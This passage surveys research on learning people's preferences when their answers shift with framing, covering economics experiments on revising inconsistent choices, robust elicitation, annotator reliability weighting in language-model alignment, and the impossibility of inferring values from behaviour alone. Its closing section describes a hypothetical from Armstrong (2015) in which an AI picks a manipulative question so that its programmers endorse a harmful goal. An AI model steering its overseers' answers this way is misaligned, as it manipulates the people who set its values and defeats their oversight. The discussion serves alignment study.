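This approach can leave some options unranked, and more of them as the questioner adds frames, because a new frame can remove a ranking but never add one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices across every conceivable situation might be too inconsistent to serve as a guide. Random slips add to the problem, since a single slip is enough to remove a ranking, and someone who departs from their usual answer 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of slipping at least once in ten askings. In practice, the questioner would have to ignore reversals between frames that are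 no more common than reversals when the wording stays the same.

Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person, but ask them to defend each exclusion openly. This restores some of the lost rankings, but someone has to judge which frames are misleading. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who prefers one option a day ahead and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the later one because the person can then appreciate the reward properly. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts cannot settle this from the choices alone.

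### Learning from people the frame does not move

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) object that most datasets record each person's choice in only one frame, so an analyst cannot tell whose choices conflict across frames. They also point out that Bernheim and Rangel's rule yields nothing about the people whose choices do change with the frame. They do not want to rely on a detailed model of behaviour either, because rival models often fit the same data but imply different preferences.

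Their method needs only the share choosing an option in each of two frames, and it makes four assumptions:

- The frame does not change which option a person prefers.
- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would answer. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option. Goldin and Reck call this the consistency principle.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. They call this frame monotonicity.

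In the journalist survey, 36 percent would admit communist reporters when that question came first and 73 percent when it came second. Under monotonicity, everyone who says yes when the question comes first would also say yes when it comes second, so 36 percent would say yes in either order. Similarly, the 27 percent who say no when it comes second would say no in either order. The remaining 37 percent would change their answer. Among the consistent people, the share who say yes is

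0.36 / (0.36 + 0.27) = 57 percent

If Y(0) is the lower share and Y(1) the higher, the formula is Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)). It doesn't require any respondent to answer twice.

The consistency principle gives no information about the preferences of the other 37 percent. The share of the whole population that wanted to admit the reporters could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of this group did, to 73 percent, if all of them did.

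Monotonicity may not hold here. When the question about American reporters came first, 90 percent accepted them, so up to 10 percent had just refused them. Evenhandedness would push those people towards refusing communist reporters too, against the general trend. If 10 percent of all respondents changed their answer this way, only 26 percent would say yes in either order and 17 percent no, and the share of consistent people who say yes would rise from 57 to 60 percent. Goldin and Reck prove that people who move against the trend always pull the estimate towards one half, so without monotonicity the 57 percent becomes a minimum. The range for the whole population changes far more, widening to between 9 and 100 percent.

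The first assumption is also debatable, because evenhandedness may change what people want as well as what they answer.

The table shows how much the conclusion from this one survey depends on the assumption.

| Assumption | Share of the population that would admit communist reporters |
|---|---|
| Asking about communist reporters first is neutral | 36% |
| Asking about them second is neutral | 73% |
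| The two orders push equally in opposite directions (choice model) | 55% |
| Goldin and Reck's four assumptions | 36% to 73% |
| The four assumptions, and people who change their answer have the same preferences as people who don't | 57% |
| The four assumptions without monotonicity | 9% to 100% |

Goldin and Reck tested the method on a pension plan at a large American health-care and insurance company. When new employees had to opt in, 49.1 percent joined. After the company began enrolling them automatically in 1998, 85.9 percent participated. The method implies that 63.2 percent would have made the same choice under either policy, and that 77.7 percent of those preferred to join. Among all employees, the share who preferred to join lies between 49.1 and 85.9 percent.

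Narrowing that range requires knowing how the employees whose choice depended on the default differ from the others. Goldin and Reck found signs of a difference related to pay. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among employees who chose consistently, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to prefer joining. When Goldin and Reck extrapolated only between employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 75.0 percent of all employees preferred to join. A model in which people stay with the default when little is at stake gave 69.2 percent. Both estimates show a majority preferring to join, but they differ by 5.8 points.

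One result supports their reading of the choices. Employees could keep the company's contributions only if they stayed for two years. The estimated preference for joining was higher in groups where more people stayed that long, as one would expect if the estimates reflect the employees' real circumstances.

A questioner can learn more about the people a frame moves by weakening the frame's effect. Goldin and Reck give an invented example about letting an internet company use personal data. In one group, 40 percent allow it when they have to opt in and 65 percent when they have to opt out, so 40 percent would allow it under either policy and 35 percent would refuse under either. A second group chooses more carefully, perhaps because it has more time, and the shares become 45 and 50 percent. Now 45 percent would allow it under either policy and 50 percent would refuse. The share of people who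 choose consistently has grown by 20 percentage points, and only a quarter of that added share allow the data use, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent from the start. It would therefore have been a mistake to assume that the people the frame moved had the same preferences as the others. The comparison works only if the extra time affects how carefully people choose and not what they want.

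Averaging the answers to two wordings is not neutral either. Suppose a referendum needs a two-thirds majority, and officials print one of two wordings at random on each ballot. Sixty percent of voters would vote the same way under either wording, and three quarters of them say yes. The other 40 percent would vote yes under one wording and no under the other, so half of them vote yes. The proposal gets 45 plus 20, or 65 percent, and fails. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting only the consistent voters may be best in such cases. The proposal would then pass with 75 percent, but the count would ignore 40 percent of voters.

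Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method fails when a bias affects people equally in both frames. An employee who cares too little about the future may decline the pension under either policy, and the method would record this as a real preference for not saving.

### Keeping every set of values that fits the answers

A questioner who has to make a recommendation may not need to know the person's exact preference. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for agencies such as the one that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Officials there can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but find it very hard to state exactly how much they value efficiency against fairness.

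The analyst scores each policy on several attributes and assumes that its value to the person is a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are unknown, so the analyst starts with every possible set of weights and uses the answers to rule some out. If x_A and x_B are the scores of two policies and u is the set of weights, choosing A over B rules out any weights that do not satisfy

u · (x_A − x_B) ≥ −ε

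The number ε is the allowance for error in that answer, and the allowances for all the answers cannot add up to more than Γ. Someone can therefore make several small mistakes or one larger one without the analyst ruling out their true weights. The analyst recommends the policy with the highest worst-case value across the remaining weights.

In an invented example, a hospital compares three policies on survival and fairness. The survival-first policy scores 0.9 on survival and 0.2 on fairness, the fairness-first policy scores 0.3 and 0.8, and a compromise scores 0.5 on both. The two weights add up to 1. Before any questions, the policies' worst possible values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the hospital would recommend the compromise. A doctor then chooses the survival-first policy over the fairness-first one. With no allowance for error, survival must have a weight of at least 0.5. The survival-first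 policy is then worth at least 0.55, so the hospital recommends it. With an allowance of 0.12, the weight could be as low as 0.4 and the policy worth only 0.48, so the hospital stays with the compromise and asks another question.

To choose the next question, the analyst works out how good the recommendation would be after each possible answer, then picks the question whose least helpful answer leads to the best guaranteed result. Vayanos and colleagues also describe a version that minimises regret, the largest possible gap between the recommended policy and the best one. In their simulations, the two goals led to different questions.

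In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the method on people recruited online. They simulated 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get critical-care beds, using British data from spring and summer 2020. Participants compared the policies on outcomes such as life-years saved, overall survival and access to beds by age. After the researchers excluded careless and repeat respondents, 193 remained. Each answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. Finally, each chose between the two policies that resulted from their answers to each set.

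The average worst-case utility was 0.60 for policies based on the method's questions and 0.52 for those based on random questions. This comparison favours the method because the method maximises worst-case utility, and the figures are correct only if its assumptions about people are correct. The users' final choice between the two policies is better evidence. Of the 155 users who expressed a preference, 33 more chose the policy based on the method's questions than the one based on random questions, which implies a split of 94 to 61. The researchers found no clear effect from the order of the two sets of questions or from which policy appeared on the left.

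This is evidence that well-chosen questions help when people have only ten answers to give, but it doesn't show resistance to framing, because the researchers did not vary the wording and the final choice was itself a single question. The error allowance is also designed for random mistakes, which partly cancel out, so it grows only with the square root of the number of questions, from 0.18 after one question to 0.57 after ten with Johnston and colleagues' settings. If a frame pushes every answer the same way, the errors add up. A shift of 0.1 in each comparison could push the total error past the allowance by the fourth question, and the analyst might then rule out the person's true weights and confidently recommend the wrong policy. A larger allowance would prevent this, but it would weaken the guarantees, and someone would still have to guess how strong the frame is.

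### Weighting raters by their reliability

When several annotators compare the same two responses, standard AI training treats a 3-to-2 vote like a unanimous one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. The method assumes that every comparison has an unobserved true preference, which is either for one of the two responses or a tie. For each annotator, the model includes a table of probabilities, such as the chance of reporting a tie when the first response is truly better.

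The researchers know neither the true preferences nor these tables at the start, so they alternate between estimating each. They use the current tables to estimate the probable true preference in each comparison, use those preferences to update the tables, and repeat until the estimates settle. An annotator's reliability is the average probability of giving the right label. Two highly reliable annotators can outweigh three with low reliability.

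The researchers then give each comparison a weight in training. They first calculate the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which measures disagreement and ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and subtract it from 1. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, the result is only 0.03. If the three in the majority have a reliability of 0.9 and the other two 0.5, it rises to 0.16. A second formula then rescales the result to a weight between one half and one, so an evenly split comparison still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

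Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training on alignment benchmarks. But the method measures an annotator's reliability by how well their answers fit the pattern in everyone else's. If all the annotators see the same slanted wording and it sways most of them, the method will treat the slanted answer as the true preference and rate the people who resisted it as less reliable. It can also underrate a minority whose values differ. Huang and colleagues say the true preference is a statistical summary and does not force a single correct answer. The training still pushes the language model towards that summary, so a well-founded minority view can lose influence as if it were noise.

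### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

These methods need assumptions because no amount of data alone can separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy π is what the person would do in every possible situation, and an explanation (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that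 policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

A person may pick the certain option in the disease problem when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. Four explanations predict exactly these answers. Perhaps the person wants the certain option and the word "die" misled them, or wants the gamble and the word "saved" misled them. They may care about the wording itself and have made no mistake. Or they may want the opposite of what they choose under each wording, and so choose wrongly both times.

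The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must produce the person's whole policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd explanations need only a few more lines of code than the policy:

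- The person wants nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person wants only to do whatever the policy dictates, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what the policy dictates, and fails every time.

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations available. A sensible explanation can also be turned into another of nearly the same length by reversing both everything the person wants and the way the planner pursues it, so we cannot use simplicity to tell which of the two is right.

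These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as reversing a reward function take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest program, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. They argue for this but label it a conjecture. The problem would remain even if they were wrong, since the reversed twin is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

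Their poker example shows how this could happen with a real person. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she is judging by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer could tell which goal she had by looking at how she reached her decision, but only if they already knew what her thoughts referred to.

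In practice, most people would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets those games already assumes a lot about what people want and how they make mistakes. People often agree in these judgments, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

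### The assumption behind each method

The choice model assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, which excludes the reversed explanation. It also requires an assumption about how large the pushes are. That assumption is hard to dispute when the questioner only swaps left and right, but it is often little more than a guess when the wording changes.

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the theorem's problem by not looking for a hidden preference. They still have to assume that choices deserve respect, and to judge what counts as a frame and which situations to exclude. Their rule would not help someone who always chose against their own interests.

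Goldin and Reck's consistency principle assumes that a person who chooses the same option under both frames prefers that option. This seems reasonable when the frame is the only likely source of error. The assumption is much weaker for pensions, where people may undervalue the future whatever the default is.

Robust elicitation assumes that value is a weighted sum and that mistakes stay within the allowance. Johnston and colleagues also assume that no weight is negative, which rules out a doctor wanting fewer patients to survive. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and an easy one to accept.

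Reliability weighting assumes that annotators mostly report the true preference, but the data cannot confirm this. A model that reverses every true preference, and assumes that every annotator usually reports the opposite of the true preference, fits the data exactly as well.

Asking in more frames does not remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which includes every way of asking a question. Even then, someone has to decide which answers were mistakes. More frames can still show that an assumption is false. For example, monotonicity fails if the usual trend is towards yes but one group moves towards no. More frames can also reveal a bias that happened to be the same in the first two.

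An obvious way to resolve the disagreement is to ask the person who gave the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgments of their own values also change with details such as the order of the questions. Relying on those judgments is therefore another normative assumption, but it has the advantage of leaving the decision to the person whose preferences are at stake.

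## Showing people their inconsistencies and letting them revise

A reconsideration procedure shows people their conflicting answers and lets them change any, all or none of them. It follows up with people whose answers change with the frame, about whom Goldin and Reck's method reveals little.

Anna named patient A when the hospital asked who should get the kidney, and named patient A again when it asked who should go without. The hospital could take this up with her as follows:

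1. It records her answer to each question separately, so that she has thought about the case in both frames.
2. It puts the two questions and her answers on one screen, and asks whether the situations differ enough for different answers to make sense.
3. If Anna says they do, both answers stand, and the hospital asks for her reason.
4. If she says the answers should match, she decides which one to keep. She can still change her mind and leave both as they were, or switch both.
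5. The hospital checks her new set of answers and repeats the steps, because a change that removes one conflict can create another.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used these steps to measure how much risk people want to take with their retirement savings. They assume that a revised answer is closer to what the person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. They admit that this may not hold when people get only partway to that ideal. For example, if someone overestimates how long they will live and underestimates how much they will spend each year, the two errors roughly cancel out, so correcting only one would make their savings plan worse.

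### Students reconsider their retirement plans

The participants were 596 Cornell University students. The researchers invited 275 of them back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. The students imagined investing for retirement and chose between plans that gave them different amounts to spend each year from age 65. The choices were hypothetical, and the students earned about $40 a session whatever they chose.

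In one pair of plans, the student makes a risky investment at 35. If it does badly, the student faces a second gamble under both plans, with even chances of $108,000 and $52,000 a year. If it does well, the student gets a certain $150,000 under Plan 1, or a second gamble with even chances of $225,000 and $108,000 under Plan 2. The students compared the plans in one format that showed two rounds of even chances and another that showed the final odds. For Plan 2, these were a 25 percent chance of $225,000, a 50 percent chance of $108,000 and a 25 percent chance of $52,000. Each plan has the same odds and payoffs in both formats, yet 26.1 percent of the answers to such pairs of questions initially conflicted.

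Economists would say these students broke an axiom, a rule that rational choices are supposed to obey. Benjamin and colleagues divided the standard theory of choice under risk into six such rules, each requiring the same answer in two formats, and added transitivity, which forbids cycles. They kept each rule simple enough that students could judge its appeal without hearing an argument for it. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or tick a box saying they did not want to.

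Among the 237 students who came to both sessions, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 percent of those possible to 8.4 percent. Cycles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. When shown a conflicting pair, students made it consistent 46.0 percent of the time. As a placebo, the researchers also asked them to review a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed, and the students changed only 1.9 percent of these.

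The students lost about a third of their improvement between sessions. Their inconsistency rate rose from 11.0 percent at the end of the first session to 15.1 percent at the start of the second.

The procedure removed nearly two thirds of the inconsistencies, but settling each conflict at random would also make answers more consistent, so Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students arrived at the same choices in both sessions. Revision made the choices only slightly more stable. The share that matched across sessions rose from 68.1 percent before revision to 72.2 percent after, compared with about 49 percent expected from random choice. Most students faced different amounts of money the second time, which could justify some changes. But even among those who faced the same amounts, the match rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 percent, so more than a fifth of their revised choices still differed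 from the ones they had settled on a few weeks earlier.

Support did not grow for the rule that a choice should not depend on an option the person has already given up. Students considered a choice between a safe and a risky investment at age 50, in one version after turning down a safe income at 35 and in the other with no earlier choice. Their answers to the two versions differed in 13.9 percent of cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people really care about what they gave up. However, the explanation they tested predicts that giving up a safe income makes people take more risks, and about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

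The students' reasons for changing their answers complicate the idea that revision uncovers a preference they already had. When students changed an answer, they said they had made a mistake 45.7 percent of the time and chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" 38.4 percent of the time. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rule, and take the second to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. But the second reason fits at least as well with the view that students constructed their preferences while answering. A preference formed with both formats in view may deserve more weight than one formed with only one in view, but it is partly a product of the procedure.

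The researchers also looked for one particular format, such as the simplest, whose answers students tended to revise towards, but found none. If they had found one, a questioner could have used that format alone and skipped the review.

In these experiments, arithmetic or a simple rule shows that two answers conflict, and students can often find their mistake, but the disease problem has no such mistake to find. Benjamin and colleagues review two experiments, by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky in 1988 and by Druckman in 2001, in which some people saw a risky choice described in terms of both lives saved and lives lost. The share who took the gamble fell between the shares in the two separate versions. Druckman treated the combined version as free of framing, while McNeil and colleagues said only that it may help because it draws attention to both sides of the outcome. Neither experiment recorded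 the same person's choices in the separate versions, so they can't show how individuals settled the conflict.

### Asking which principles people want to follow

Benjamin and colleagues never stated their rules to students, so a student could accept or reject a rule only by deciding what to do with each pair of answers. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, then compared these answers with the choices people made. Their first question elicits a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences.

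Their 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, chose between lotteries with real prizes of up to $30. The researchers presented each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. Under transitivity, for example, if a participant chose blue over orange and orange over green, the rule would give them blue rather than green. Participants could apply the rule to that last choice or choose for themselves, and their decision could determine what they earned.

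The six rules included independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not available. Another was dominance, under which people should never take a lottery when the alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching each amount and a better chance of reaching some. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would accept any rule a researcher gave them. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would mean choosing green over blue.

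On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each real rule and about 10 percent accepted each absurd one. But accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Anna's agreement with a general principle about waiting time would therefore be a poor guide to her choices between patients, so the hospital needs to ask about both the principle and the choices.

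When a participant's choices broke a rule they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule and the choices together. The participant could change the choices, withdraw support for the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 such conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent, dropped the rule in 13 percent, left both as they were in 37 percent and made some other change in 3 percent. When the rule was absurd, they changed their choices in only 20 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the real rules are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising.

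It is less clear why participants left some conflicts unresolved. Some may have thought the rule was good in general but wrong in a particular case, and others may have been tired. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first review of a rule and 40 percent at their last, a rise that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of using the rule. They accepted more rules, so they had more conflicts to review, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 percent at the first review to 65 percent at the last.

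The average of 47 percent also covers large differences between rules. Participants changed their choices in 78 percent of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives and 66 percent of those with transitivity, but in only 29 percent of those with dominance, even though dominance was the rule they had accepted most often, at 90 percent. They may have liked the rule but been unable to see how their choices broke it, even with an explanation.

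A second experiment, with 500 people online, gives more reason for doubt. It tested a rule called independence, which says that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether they play it or some third lottery instead. Three quarters of participants accepted this rule and a quarter accepted its absurd opposite. When people reviewed choices that conflicted with the rule they had accepted, they changed them to fit the rule in 31 percent of cases, whichever rule it was. The people who accepted the opposite rule may have been more confused than the rest, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, for this rule, a changed choice is poor evidence that someone has recognised a mistake.

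People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the real rule in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 and 30 percent). If people changed their choices because they understood the rule, we would expect more reflective participants to do so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may instead rely on a rule when they find a choice difficult.

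### Two challenges from 2026

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules. They found evidence that people treat violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but found no such evidence for the other four rules. They suggest that those four are harder to grasp, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

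The new experiment focused on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the conclusions about the other rules presumably come from the original 110 participants. There is little data on some of those rules. The consistency rule, for example, says that someone should choose the same way whenever the same choice comes up, and Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded only seven conflicts with its opposite. A lack of evidence from so few cases does not show that people stand by their violations.

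Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, because they find that most clear violations are intentional. Their experiment at the University of Bonn kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages: rules, then lottery choices, then revision. They tested four rules and left out the absurd ones, which they suspected made the real rules look better by comparison. They called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". At the revision stage, participants reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

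They also picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one example, a random number decides which column pays out:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. Lottery 1 offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and Lottery 2 a 38 percent chance, so dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. But if the last column comes up, anyone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2.

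On average, 61 percent of participants accepted a rule, ranging from 40 to 83 percent. Herweg and colleagues then classified how each of 237 people dealt with each of the four rules, which gave 948 cases. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that fit it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. A quarter of the cases were one or the other, and about 70 percent of those were intentional. In 59 percent of cases the person never broke the rule, and the remaining 16 percent were ambiguous.

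Steven Humphrey and Nadine-Yasmine Kruse reached a similar conclusion in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024) and in a 2025 paper. Savage's axiom, also called the sure-thing principle, says that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants in these experiments read statements that challenged their earlier choices and brought out possible motives for violating the axiom. They could then revise their choices, but they often kept ones that violated it.

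### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at violations only by people who had accepted the rule, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start and then broke it. Herweg and colleagues included these people, then repeated their analysis without them. The table shows the share of clearly resolved violations in which people stood by their choices and rejected the rule.

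| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first accepted the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Branch independence is the principle that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both should not change which lottery a person chooses. The figures for Nielsen and Rehbeck are derived from their published percentages. They are only roughly comparable with the others, because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted each violation separately and used different lotteries. Their figure for branch independence is based on only 22 violations.

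Leaving out the people who had not accepted a rule lowers Herweg and colleagues' figures by about 30 points for each rule. But a large gap remains for three of the four rules, so the counting method explains only part of the disagreement. For the fourth, dominance, the gap reverses, with Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants rejecting the rule more often.

The layout of the lotteries does not seem to explain the gap either. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer layout, which does not show which outcomes occur together. Between 71 and 87 percent of the clear violations of transitivity, consistency and branch independence were still intentional. Nobody violated dominance in this layout, probably because it made the better lottery obvious.

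The remaining changes are the absurd rules, the name "choice assistant", the joint review and the choice of lotteries. Reviewing several choices together could matter because a person who sees that they have broken a rule twice may conclude that they don't believe in it, while someone who reviews each violation separately may see only a series of slips. Herweg and colleagues made all these changes at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which ones mattered.

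Herweg and colleagues also apply the label "intentional" generously. Someone who turned down a rule at the start, broke it and changed nothing at the review counts as an intentional violator, while someone who accepted the rule, broke it and changed nothing counts as ambiguous. Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result and answered that people changed their mind about the rule in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. But in about seven in ten intentional cases, people had turned the rule down at the start and left that choice unchanged. Turning down a rule does not always mean rejecting it, because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it determine their choices.

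The answer probably depends on the rule and on how the researcher presents it. The studies agree most on two easily understood rules, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Bayle and colleagues support Nielsen and Rehbeck on both, and Benjamin and colleagues also found that cycles almost disappeared. But Herweg and colleagues found that most clear violations of transitivity were intentional when regret gave people a reason for them.

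### Pressure to look consistent

The central objection to all these experiments is that confronting people with a contradiction pressures them to remove it. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to see and provide it. A person who changes an answer for this reason has learned nothing about their own values. Benjamin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach and used several controls against it.

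One control is to let people keep their original answers. Cornell students could say that different answers made sense, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could drop the rule. Many people took these options, so the pressure to revise was not overwhelming. But the options may not feel equally acceptable. Benjamin and colleagues noticed afterwards that they had told students "In one question you chose" one option, "but in another question" the other, and that "but" hints at an error. They recommend "and" instead. They had also given matching options the same letters in both formats, which may have suggested to students that their choices should match.

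Students changed only 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs, so a request to review an answer does not by itself make people change it. But the placebo pairs don't show whether students revised their conflicting answers because they saw a mistake or because they felt pressure to look consistent. Every placebo pair was already consistent, so both explanations predict hardly any changes to those pairs and many changes to conflicting ones.

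The rule that gained no support is better evidence that students were judging the rules on their merits. If they had wanted only to please the researchers, they should have removed their inconsistencies with this rule too. They removed many others, but these stayed about as common as before. But this rule may have been harder to follow, or its conflicts may have been less obvious on the screen.

The absurd rules show that people don't accept everything a researcher proposes. But people may still be trying to look sensible, which would also lead them to accept the sensible rules and reject the absurd ones. Benjamin and colleagues add that a rule stated on its own can be seductive, because nothing on the screen gives a reason to break it. Including absurd rules doesn't solve this problem, because they give no good reason to break the sensible ones either.

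Researchers can balance the pressure to revise by presenting arguments on both sides, but they can't be sure that the arguments are equally strong. Humphrey and Kruse's statements about motives may have given people an excuse to keep their answers. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives read arguments for and against the rules, then talked them through the rules for about half an hour. Most of their choices ended up consistent with the rules, but later researchers worried that he had swayed them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained violations to people in 1974, few revised their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as a sign that pressure may not be a major factor, but Slovic and Tversky's study was small and its choices were hypothetical.

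Researchers can also let people review their answers without mentioning any conflict between them. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, gave 96 students six gambles, each with a 10, 40 or 80 percent chance of winning or losing $20. In one task, students chose between each gamble and its average value. In the other, they stated the most they would pay to play each gamble, or to avoid it if they could only lose money. After both tasks, they looked over all twelve answers together and could change any of them.

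The gap between the two tasks remained. For the 32 students who set prices first, the clearest case was the 80 percent chance of winning $20, which is worth $16 on average. After the joint review, 75 percent still priced it below $16, but 59 percent still chose it over a certain $16. At least a third of these students must therefore have done both. The students weren't ignoring the review, since only 19 of the 96 in the experiment never changed an answer. Some may have had a reason for the difference, because in the pricing task they could lose money by paying for a gamble and winning nothing.

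Harbaugh and colleagues do not describe anyone pointing out conflicts to participants. Their result could mean that people need help to see that a price and a choice disagree, or that much of the improvement in other experiments comes from having conflicts pointed out. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that experiments that don't confront people with their inconsistencies give a lower bound on how far people would move towards the rules after more thorough deliberation. In one such experiment that they review, by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people who could revise some of their earlier choices moved about a quarter of the way from their original score to full consistency, so some improvement occurs even when nobody points out the conflict.

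Asking people whether they felt pressure to please the experimenters doesn't settle whether it affected their choices. Cornell students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in 0.6 percent of their revisions and 2.6 percent of their decisions not to revise. Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these answers, and people who want to please a researcher are unlikely to admit it.

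Pressure to look consistent can explain why someone makes two answers match, but not why they would give the same answer again weeks later. The small rise in agreement between the Cornell sessions is therefore some evidence that revision moved students towards preferences of their own. The rise might also come from more careful reading, or from a simple rule of thumb such as always taking the safer plan. Benjamin and colleagues found little sign that students used such rules, however.

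Benjamin and colleagues propose sharper tests. Researchers could give two different options the same letter and see whether people make their choices match anyway. They could also ask people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original. If many people agreed to that too, their first revision would be weak evidence of what they value.

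## How a questioner can steer what is learned

The methods described so far work best when the questioner has no stake in the answer. An AI system that must learn a person's preference and then satisfy it has a stake, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that assigns equal probability to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It scores one point per cake if baking is the right goal, or one point per death if killing is. It can also ask its programmers, whose answer determines which goal is right.

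Now suppose the wording determines the answer, so that a dull question gets "cake" and a seductive one gets "death". After the dull question, the AI makes one cake and scores 1. After the seductive question, it causes three deaths and scores 3. If it doesn't ask, it also causes three deaths, but these have only an even chance of being right, so its expected score is 1.5. The AI therefore scores highest by asking the seductive question and lowest by asking the dull one.

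The AI might not detect the problem from its model of people. If it assumes that people answer rationally, it can conclude that they value death after a seductive question and cake after a dull one. That explanation fits every answer, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

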